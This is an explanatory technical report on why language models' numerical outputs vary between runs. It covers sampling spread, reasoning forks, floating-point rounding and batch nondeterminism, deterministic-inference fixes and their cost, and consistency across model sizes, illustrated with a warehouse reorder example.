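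These penalties can miss the most serious mistakes. SMMD adds no penalty where the correct token is not a number. If each digit is a separate token and the correct number is 40, predicting an extra zero incurs only the ordinary loss, because the number should have ended. A penalty based only on digit values also treats a wrong tens digit like a wrong units digit. NTIL gives more weight to digits in higher places and checks the size of the whole number, but Zuo and colleagues report that it takes several times as long to compute as cross-entropy.

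One of the methods, Gaussian cross-entropy, could even increase run-to-run spread. It replaces the single correct digit in the training target with a small bell curve centred on that digit. At the width Zuo and colleagues used, a correct digit of 4 gets a target probability of about 79%, while 3 and 5 get nearly 11% each. If a model learned that target exactly for the tens digit, about a fifth of its orders would have the wrong tens digit when sampled at a temperature of 1.

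The evidence that distance-aware training improves predictions is mixed. Zuo and colleagues report that SMMD gave more exactly correct answers than cross-entropy across models of 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. But Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, compared training on cross-entropy and CRPS when every example had an exact answer. Cross-entropy did slightly better even on CRPS, averaging 0.2165 against 0.2197 (lower is better). With enough examples, a model can apparently learn which numbers are close together without a loss that accounts for distance.

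Neither comparison measured run-to-run spread, and better training would not necessarily reduce it. A model achieves the best expected CRPS by matching the true distribution of outcomes. If the outcomes vary widely, so will that model's sampled answers.

### How reasoning before the number changes the spread

Many prompts ask a model to explain its reasoning before giving a number, which adds random draws that can affect the answer. In the warehouse, one run might begin with the supplier's delays and end with an order of 50, while another begins with last week's low sales and ends with an order of 40.

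Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to find the tokens that most affect a model's final answer. They recorded one answer from GPT-3.5, an older hosted model. At each token, they substituted other likely tokens, let the model finish the text many times, and counted the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely until token 34, when almost all the probability moved to a wrong one. They argue that the earlier text has largely determined the final answer by the time the model reaches it. The model can therefore give its answer a very high probability at the last step even when a new run would produce a different one.

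Small models also have these forks, sometimes at ordinary words. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. "Invited" was already among its three highest-scoring choices, and continuing with that word led to the correct answer. The examples come from greedy decoding with and without a change to the model's internal calculations, but random sampling could also select the lower-ranked word.

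In harder mathematical problems, forks often occur within the calculation. The method in *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) branched most often at digits, variables and operators such as plus and minus signs. On one set of competition problems, 83% of the branching points fell during or just after a key step.

Reasoning adds branching points, but it may still narrow the spread of answers by making one much more likely than the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9 and examined the probability of each score. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of this distribution averaged about 0.8 points when the model gave a score immediately and 0.5 when it wrote an explanation first. A possible explanation, from *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026),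 is that reasoning usually ends with an explicit conclusion, which settles the final choice but has less effect on how the model ranks the alternatives.

However, Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation per rating by greedy decoding, so their figure leaves out the differences between explanations. The total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance after a given explanation + variance between the averages for different explanations

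Suppose the warehouse model, without reasoning, orders 40 or 50 units with equal probability. The standard deviation is 5. Now suppose it first writes one of two equally likely explanations, one of which always leads to 40 and the other to 50. The standard deviation is zero once the explanation is written, but it is still 5 across repeated runs.

A model that reasons can still give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), a model answered 1,000 questions 16 times each with the same reasoning procedure and settings. All 16 answers agreed on only 457 questions. The experiment had no version without reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning reduced or increased the disagreement.

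In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, though they asked for random numbers from 1 to 100 rather than recommendations. The models answered 42 every time with reasoning off, but their answers varied when it was on, although some numbers were still much too common.

Lehmann and colleagues' work on comparing quantities suggests why a model's numbers can still vary between runs when it reasons before answering. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models' comparisons more consistent with their own numerical estimates, but some inconsistencies remained. In many of the explanations the researchers read, the model appeared to settle on an answer before producing any figures, then use the figures to justify it.

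The effect of reasoning on total spread thus seems to depend on the task. To measure it for reorder quantities, the warehouse's technician would need to sample many complete answers with reasoning and many without. Reading the probabilities after only one explanation would understate the spread.

### Reading the distribution without repeated runs

Repeated sampling is a slow way to learn about probabilities that the model has already computed. Yan and colleagues show how to calculate the exact chance of crossing a threshold from the digit probabilities. Their method requires numbers of a fixed length, so the warehouse orders become 040, 050 and 100. An order reaches 50 units if its first digit is at least 1, which has a probability of 0.050. It also reaches 50 if the first digit is 0, with a probability of 0.950, and the second is then at least 5, with a probability of 0.426:

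0.050 + 0.950 × 0.426 = 0.454

The software obtains these probabilities without generating any answers, by running the model once on the prompt followed by the digits of the threshold. The result is far more precise than the technician's count of four contracts in ten runs. But the technician would need access to the logits and would have to use the same fixed format in normal operation, since a different format could change the probabilities. If the model writes an explanation before the number, the probabilities apply only when the number follows that particular explanation.

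Piskorz and colleagues tried to estimate the distribution from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. For each series of numbers they gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to continue, they recorded activations from its last eight layers before it wrote anything, and they sampled 100 continuations. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the distribution of the samples from the activations alone.

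The probe identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. Its 95% intervals contained 95% to 96% of the model's sampled answers on artificial data. It also predicted the next value in the series about as accurately as an average of 20 to 25 samples. Llama 2 writes each digit separately, so these results suggest that the model has information about later digits, and about how widely its answers will vary, before it writes the first digit.

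The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained it on some real datasets and tested it on others, its 90% intervals contained 82% of the model's answers. When they trained it only on artificial data, the intervals contained 68%. Each model also needs its own probe, and building one requires the repeated sampling it is meant to replace. For a single prompt, running the model 100 times would be simpler.

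A model's activations also contain information about points where its written reasoning could go different ways. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used activations to predict and control a model's uncertainty as it reasoned. Altering the activations could redirect the answer more easily when several outcomes were still likely.

### Whether the spread reflects real uncertainty

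A model might recommend 40 in one run and 50 in another because the evidence supports both numbers. The spread might also come from the temperature setting, the model's training or the popularity of round numbers. The cause matters because a firm could use the spread as a warning if it reflected real uncertainty about the right quantity.

There is good evidence that the less likely answers contain useful information. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, averaging Llama 2's samples gave a mean squared error of 0.0555, compared with 0.0668 for its greedy answer. If the samples had only added noise around the greedy answer, averaging them would not have improved on it.

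Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama 3.1 rate pairs of texts without reasoning. In 35% of pairs, both texts had the same most likely score. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, still identified the better text in 69% of those pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A small model can also learn a realistic spread from data. Yan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on artificial outcomes that fell into two groups, and the model's digit probabilities reproduced both groups. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that a large model, Gemini 3, wrote longer reasoning about questions on which people's estimates varied more. This is weaker evidence, because longer reasoning may be a sign of uncertainty but does not measure spread.

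There is also strong evidence that the spread is partly an artefact. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The finished model gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. On the same task, the base model, an earlier version without the final stages of training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%, so the difference came from training. Temperatures from 0 to 2 did not produce an even spread, and higher ones led to many unusable answers.

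*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models also produce too little variation when a prompt specifies how much there should be. Asked to sample human heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, all the models produced standard deviations of only about 1 to 6 cm. But both studies asked for random values, whereas the warehouse asks for the best order. A model could be bad at producing random values and still vary its recommendations more when the stock data are ambiguous.

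The relative probabilities seem to contain some information about uncertainty, but the spread in units is not a reliable estimate of it. In the reorder example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the standard deviation from 13 to 6.3 units without giving the model any new information about the part.

Uncertain demand does not justify varying the recommended order, even if the model represents that uncertainty perfectly. In Liu and colleagues' inventory problem, demand varied widely, but the most profitable order was always 225 units. A model that correctly accounted for the uncertainty when calculating the order would return 225 in every run.

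## Why outputs can change with randomness turned off

With greedy decoding, the warehouse model should recommend the same quantity every time it is given the same stock summary. In practice, it may recommend 40 units in one run and 50 in the next, because the logits can change slightly between runs. When the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can reverse their order and change which one is selected.

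### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractions in floating-point format, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Horace He's September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example with three significant digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,250, because only the first three digits of the exact sum, 1,253.4, fit.

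Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between values, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1.0 and adding 0.0016 and then 0.0027 gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

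Each logit depends on many thousands of additions, so there are many chances for their order to change the result. Horace He shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up each time. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different results.

### How other requests change the order

A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that calculate in parallel, and a single request leaves most of them idle. Serving software therefore groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and they usually divide the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size.

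With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for different requests, but with a small one, the kernel may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy. For example, one core would add 100 terms in sequence, whereas five cores would add 20 each and then combine the subtotals. The terms are the same, but the rounding happens at different points.

The warehouse's prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when it runs alone on a server than when it shares a batch with 15 other requests, even though the content of those requests is not used in its calculation. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result stays the same whatever else is in the batch. Many standard kernels are not batch-invariant.

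The size of the effect depends on details that users rarely see. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the logits of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model when it processed texts alone and in batches. With 256-token texts, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 55% of steps. With 512-token texts, it changed nothing, apparently because the kernels added numbers in the same order in both cases. A technician who tested only 512-token prompts could wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same output for the same input.

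Such quirks may also explain why studies have found different effects of batch size. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities varied more as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the typical change in the gap differed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64.

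### How a near-tie turns 40 into 50

The spacing between bfloat16 values grows with the size of the number. Between 16 and 32 it is 0.125, so the values nearest to 20 are 19.875, 20 and 20.125. Suppose the warehouse model's exact logits for the first digit are 20.05 for "4" and 20.00 for "5". Both round to 20, so the two tokens tie. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that greedy decoding in the serving program SGLang settles a tie by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If "4" comes first, the model orders 40 units.

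In the next run, the prompt shares a batch with other requests, which changes the order of addition. The score for "5" before the final rounding is now 20.07 instead of 20.00, and it rounds to 20.125. The score for "4" still rounds to 20. Because "5" now has the higher score, the model orders 50 units and the firm enters the bulk contract.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a similar case with words. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap was about 0.125 in the first run, the size of one step in the warehouse example, and almost zero in the second.

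Number formats with more digits have smaller steps between values, and the model's top choice changes, or flips, less often. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had the small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token predictions, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and counted how many flipped.

| Number format | Spacing near 20 | Changed top choices |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.125 | 320 |
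| float16 (16 bits) | 0.0156 | 45 |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.0000019 | 0 |

Whether a token is at risk of flipping depends largely on the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. In another float16 test, all 62 flips occurred among the 1,405 predictions with a margin below 0.05, and none of the other 31,235 predictions changed.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured flips in bfloat16 for five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only tokens generated before a run had diverged. In four of the five models, the replacement was always one of the three highest-scoring tokens. A flip in the warehouse would therefore be more likely to produce another plausible order than nonsense, which would make it harder to catch.

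The softmax formula shows why confident predictions are safer. If a token has probability p and its logit changes by a small amount d, its probability changes by roughly:

p × (1 − p) × d

A change of 0.125 in a logit moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues saw this pattern over 50 runs on each of four types of processor. The logits varied by similar amounts regardless of the probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 10% and 90%. The variation was also similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

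A single changed token can change everything after it, because each later token depends on the text so far. Gond and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them with batching. In most of the answers they examined, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, the two versions usually had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

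Yuan and colleagues attribute the greater risk of changes in long answers to rounding errors that build up as the text grows. Chu and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's stored intermediate results with and without batching. The differences stayed flat until the two runs first chose different tokens, then jumped by about 41 to 44 times in Llama 3.1. Their results suggest that long answers are risky mainly because they contain more near-ties between possible tokens, not because rounding errors build up.

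If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, a three-token answer would change about 1.5% of the time and a 100-token explanation about 39% of the time. Real flips happen mostly where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so the risk varies widely between prompts, and a changed word in the explanation may not change the final number. Asking for only the number would still remove many opportunities for a flip.

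### Thread timing or batch size

Until recently, many engineers blamed this variation on the timing of parallel calculations. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or separate strands of calculation, at once. If a kernel adds partial results in the order the threads finish, and that order varies randomly, the rounded total will vary too. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation in their paper, and He's post quotes the passage. In a 2025 blog entry also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the software developer Simon Willison admitted he had believed it.

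He argued that thread timing is not the main cause. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, although thousands of threads were running in parallel. Some kernels add results in the order that threads finish, using an operation called an atomic add, but language models typically don't use atomic adds when generating text.

Both explanations start from rounding but differ on what changes the order of addition. In the Thinking Machines account, it is the batch size, which rises and falls with traffic. A server given an identical set of requests would return identical answers, but a single user controls only one of those requests, so the answers can appear to vary at random.

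To test this, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

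Removing the effect of batching removed all the differences on this server, which is strong evidence that batching caused them. But the test used a single prompt and a very large model, so it provides little evidence about how often short numerical answers change. A reply of 102 tokens or fewer would have shown no variation.

Other work supports this explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty processed every text alone twice before trying batches, and the two runs matched in every valid test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem, and SGLang has adopted the fix.

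### How much accuracy and answers vary

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured what happens when the hardware changes as well. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write long chains of reasoning before answering. Each model answered the same mathematics and programming questions with greedy decoding in 12 setups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32).

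The effect was largest in the reasoning models. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. For Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons more briefly, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.71 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can change the accuracy a lot.

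On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the same DeepSeek model's text differed between setups on more than 90% of problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2% in the more precise float32.

These figures are a poor estimate of strict run-to-run spread, because changing the type of GPU changes the system. They are more relevant to a firm that tests a model on one machine and installs it on another. A warehouse that keeps the same server would face only the variation caused by batching.

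Atil and colleagues studied hosted models, where customers cannot see the hardware or the batches. They had five models, from GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B, answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

Consistency depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Mixtral 8x7B did so on 7% of the mathematics questions. Longer answers also tended to be less consistent.

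The researchers could only speculate about what happened inside the hosted services. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its results were deterministic. This fits the batching explanation, but the test removed several optimisations at once, so it cannot show which one caused the variation.

### What a fixed seed controls

A fixed seed gives the software the same sequence of random numbers each time, so sampled answers should be repeatable if everything else stays the same. The seed does not control the logits. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so fixing the seed normally has no effect on it.

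A rounding difference can change a sampled answer even when the random number is identical. In the earlier reorder example at a temperature of 1, the first digit was "4" with probability 0.546. Suppose the software chooses "4" whenever its random number falls below that probability. If the fixed seed gives 0.54, the model orders 40 units. But if rounding lowers the logit for "4" by 0.03, its probability drops to 0.539, and the software chooses "5" with the same random number.

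Batching can also change which random numbers a request receives. Gond and colleagues report that the standard sampling function in the PyTorch software library is not repeatable when requests run in batches. SGLang added a replacement that calculates each request's random values from that request's own seed.

A fixed seed therefore makes output repeatable only if the logits are repeatable too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for another widely used serving program, describes using a fixed seed with batch-invariant kernels. With both, the same request should return the same text at a temperature of 0.7, whatever the batch size.

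### What the fixes cost

Batch-invariant kernels always add the terms for a given request in the same order. They are slower because they cannot adapt to the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. The mode also slows requests that do not need it. When one of 11 simultaneous requests required repeatable output, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

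Newer systems have reduced this slowdown. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept many of the fast kernels and held constant only the batch-dependent values used to select them. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. They tested it on models with 30 and 70 billion parameters running on several GPUs, so the slowdown for a small model on one GPU may differ.

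Another approach keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batch. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to consistent shapes. This works because most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the overall shape stays the same.

Besides batch size, the way the software divides up the prompt and whether it reuses stored results from earlier requests can also vary. When *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while also changing these factors, both modes still produced different logits. Deterministic mode therefore doesn't guarantee identical results, and operators should test it with their own settings.

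Higher precision makes near-ties much rarer. In float32, the example logits of 20.05 and 20.00 are about 26,000 steps apart, so ordinary rounding errors could not swap them. Yuan and colleagues report that float32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. The parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model would take up 12 gigabytes instead of 6, which may be practical for a warehouse but not for a busy public service.

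Yuan and colleagues also developed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups.

LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the fast kernels and then checks it. Every few dozen tokens, the same model reprocesses the recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, which gives a repeatable reference. If all the tokens match, the software releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, substitutes the reference token and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results so that small differences cannot affect later tokens.

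The slowdown depends on how many requests need checking. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the unrestricted rate of 931. When every request in a large workload needed repeatable output, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one test, where it was 6% slower. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during each check, which can cause delays at low traffic.

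Chu and colleagues reduced the number of checks by rechecking a token only when the margin between the top two logits was below a chosen threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, their system checked 18.56% of tokens and made every tested answer repeat exactly. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed checks on 49.5% of tokens. They chose the threshold from test results, so the system could still miss a flip at an unusually wide margin on new prompts.

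Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties through training. They added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

penalty = max(0, m − margin)

Here m is the target margin, set to 1.5 in their main test. A margin of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 1.2, and a margin of 2 incurs none. They chose 1.5 because almost all the batching effects they measured were no larger than 0.75. With a margin of 1.5, the top logit could fall by 0.75 and the runner-up could rise by 0.75 without the runner-up overtaking it.

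On school mathematics problems, 38.1% of answers changed with batching, compared with 53.8% for the same 0.5-billion-parameter model after ordinary fine-tuning. The number of flips fell by 35%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the benefit did not carry over to programming tasks. The warehouse would therefore need to train on its own kind of prompts, and more than a third of answers might still change.

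### When one local model should repeat itself

A small model on a single computer can avoid most of these drawbacks. If it handles one request at a time, with greedy decoding or a fixed seed, the kernels should perform the same additions in the same order every time. The model file, number format, software version, settings and hardware must also stay the same. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's solo runs and Atil and colleagues' local test both support this.

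Outputs are most likely to change when the software sends several requests at once. The warehouse might submit all its parts together to finish sooner, but then the order for one part could depend slightly on how many others are in the queue. Processing the parts separately is slower, but the warehouse can do it overnight. At the 3.84 seconds per decision that Wang and colleagues measured for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 parts would take about 64 minutes.

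Stored results are a less obvious cause. Many serving programs save the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. The first run then processes the whole prompt, while later runs process only the part that is not stored. This can change the order in which numbers are added, even if no other request is running. If the first run gives one answer and all later runs give a different one, turning this feature off is worth trying.

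Software updates, a new graphics card or a different number of GPUs can also change the result. According to its *Reproducibility* page, vLLM doesn't guarantee repeatable output by default, and can do so only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. Users need to turn on batch invariance to get repeatable output from a live server. For jobs that run without one, they can fix the scheduling of requests instead.

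A technician can check a local setup by repeating a range of real prompts under normal working conditions and comparing both the saved logits and the recommended orders. Two runs may both recommend 40 units even though their logits differ. Comparing the logits would then show the technician that the system is not fully repeatable, before a near-tie between tokens changes an order.

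## How much small models vary, and how they compare with large ones

Repeated-run experiments have produced conflicting results on whether small models vary more than large ones. On multiple-choice questions, models with 8 billion parameters changed their answers far more often than models with about 70 billion. In several other experiments, the smallest model varied the least. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in temperature, answer length and where the models ran, so the warehouse can infer little about variation in its own orders from a model's size alone.

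### Repeated runs that return numbers

When Naphade and colleagues made ten identical requests for a learning rate, the smaller models' answers varied widely. A larger experiment, *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no variation in a small model. In it, models estimated the strength of cause-and-effect relationships. For each variable in a published diagram of causes, they received a list of the direct causes, with their units and permitted ranges, and had to write an equation. In one example, the model proposed that a person's yearly income, in units of $10,000, equals −10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × home ownership, where ownership is 1 for owners and 0 for renters. The coefficient 1.5 means that each year of age adds $15,000. The model has to choose such numbers based on a written description, as it would a reorder quantity.

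The researchers ran four models 25 times on each of seven diagrams, with the temperature at zero. They reported the spread in the models' error scores, but not in the coefficients. To compute their main score, they rescaled the coefficients in each equation so that units did not matter, then measured how far they were from published values. The published confidence intervals imply that this score had a standard deviation of at most 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the six diagrams where it gave usable equations. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 on the same six diagrams.

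The coefficients may have varied even where the error score stayed steady, because two different sets can be equally far from the truth. The scores also leave out the constant in each equation, such as the −10 in the income example. But the 8-billion-parameter model's other scores hardly varied either. The clearest exception was the number of equations that ranked the causes in the right order in a diagram about stock markets. That number averaged 2.88, which is consistent with three equations in 22 runs and two equations in the other 3 runs.

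The larger Llama's coefficients sometimes varied widely between runs. On a diagram about credit card spending, its error before rescaling averaged about 27,000, with a standard deviation of about 32,000, so at least one coefficient must have changed by thousands. The smaller model's error on that diagram was 2,463 in every run.

Some of the larger model's spread may come from changes in its prompt. After each proposal, the software checked whether the equation could produce values outside the permitted range. If it could, the software added the rejected equation and an error message to the prompt and asked again. Only the first attempt in each run therefore used an identical prompt, and a slight difference in that attempt could change the second prompt.

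The larger model was sometimes the steadier one. When the prompt also described how the causes affect one another, the smaller model's main error score on a food security diagram had a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the larger model's score did not change.

Automated grading also produces numbers, but the available tests mostly use larger models. In *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three models each graded student work three times at a temperature of 0.1. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are hosted models of undisclosed size, and Llama 4 Scout, which has far more than 10 billion parameters. Some tasks called for a numerical score and others for a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

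The paper concludes that scores varied more than labels, but it measured the two differently. The measure for scores was the average standard deviation of the three answers, which was between 0.032 and 0.053 points for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the prompt. Labels were measured by the average share of the three answers that matched the most common one, generally between 98.6% and 99.3%.

The standard deviations of the scores can be roughly converted into the share of scores that changed, which can then be compared with the share of labels that changed. If two of three scores match and the other is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.58. If every change were like this, GPT-4o-mini's averages would mean that about 6% to 9% of its scores changed in one of the three runs, compared with about 2% to 4% of its labels. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures would be about 32% to 68% of scores and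 7% to 11% of labels. Some tasks used scales of up to 60 points, so larger changes in fewer answers could produce the same averages. The conversion still supports the paper's conclusion, especially for Llama.

Seuti and Ray Choudhury attribute most of this variation to the models' scoring rather than to random sampling, because a temperature of 0.1 is so low. That may understate the role of sampling. If the logits of two scores differ by 0.1, a model choosing between them at that temperature would still pick the less likely one 27% of the time. The requests also went through OpenRouter, which can send requests for an open model to different companies' servers, and this might have added to Llama's spread.

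All three models' scores also varied more on short factual answers than on essays, even though the short answers gave the models less text to assess. Llama 4 Scout's average standard deviation was 0.60 points on the short answers and 0.31 on the essays.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested how well models agree with their own earlier judgements. They ran each model three times with the same prompts and settings, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

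alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when one answer is very common. If 95% of a warehouse's orders fall below the contract threshold, two unrelated sets of orders with that proportion would lead to the same decision about 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

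When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and 0.79 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

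The models also rated summaries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly consistent when rating coherence and factual accuracy, but all three models were unreliable when rating fluency. A model's consistency on one rating scale is therefore weak evidence of its consistency on another, even for the same text.

Haldar and Hockenmaier report that newer and larger models were more consistent from run to run. Their results support this for newer models but not for larger ones, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the largest of the three models and the least consistent.

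These grading results show that numerical answers can change at low temperatures, and that the task can affect the spread as much as the choice of model. Applying either finding to stock orders is an inference, because none of the results directly measures the spread in orders recommended by a small model.

### Evidence that small models vary more

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. They called a question SURE if the model chose the same option, right or wrong, at least nine times, and UNSURE otherwise. The ten warehouse runs used earlier would be UNSURE, because the most common order, 40 units, appeared only five times.

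The main test, MMLU-Redux, consists of general-knowledge questions with four options each. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was SURE. An "instruct" model is a base model trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
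| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite 3.1 8B, instruct | 78% | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The gap between small and large models is wide at every temperature and grows as the temperature rises. Between the Llama instruct model and Llama 3.3 70B, it is 19 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3 and 44 at 1.0.

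Narrower margins in the small models could explain this pattern. Suppose a model is choosing between two options whose logits differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time and has a 20% chance of being SURE. At 0.3, it picks that option 97% of the time and has a 96% chance of being SURE. If the logits differ by 3 instead, the chance of being SURE is 92% even at a temperature of 1. A model with many margins near 1 would therefore look fairly steady at low temperatures but very unsteady at high ones.

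Variation depends on training as well as size. At a temperature of 1.0, the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Granite 3.1 8B were SURE on at least four times as many questions as their base versions, which have the same number of parameters. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that the final stages of training concentrated Qwen3-8B's probability on a few digits. Comparing a small base model with a large instruct model would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of size.

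Training a small model on a specialist subject sometimes closes the gap. Pinhanez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam. MedLlama3, a small model trained on medical data, was SURE on 96% of them at a temperature of 0.3 and 88% at 1.0. The general Llama 3 8B instruct model was SURE on 87% and 55%. But another medical model, BioMistral 7B, was SURE on only 35% at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 43% for the general model it was built from. A firm that trains a small model on its own stock records might get orders that vary less from run to run, but it would need to test whether the training had that effect.

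A model that gives its usual answer only 90% of the time would still earn the SURE label in 74% of ten-run tests. The paper calls the label "0.99-consistency" because a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time would almost always pass. If a model with 90% consistency placed an automated order every night, the quantity could be unusual one night in ten.

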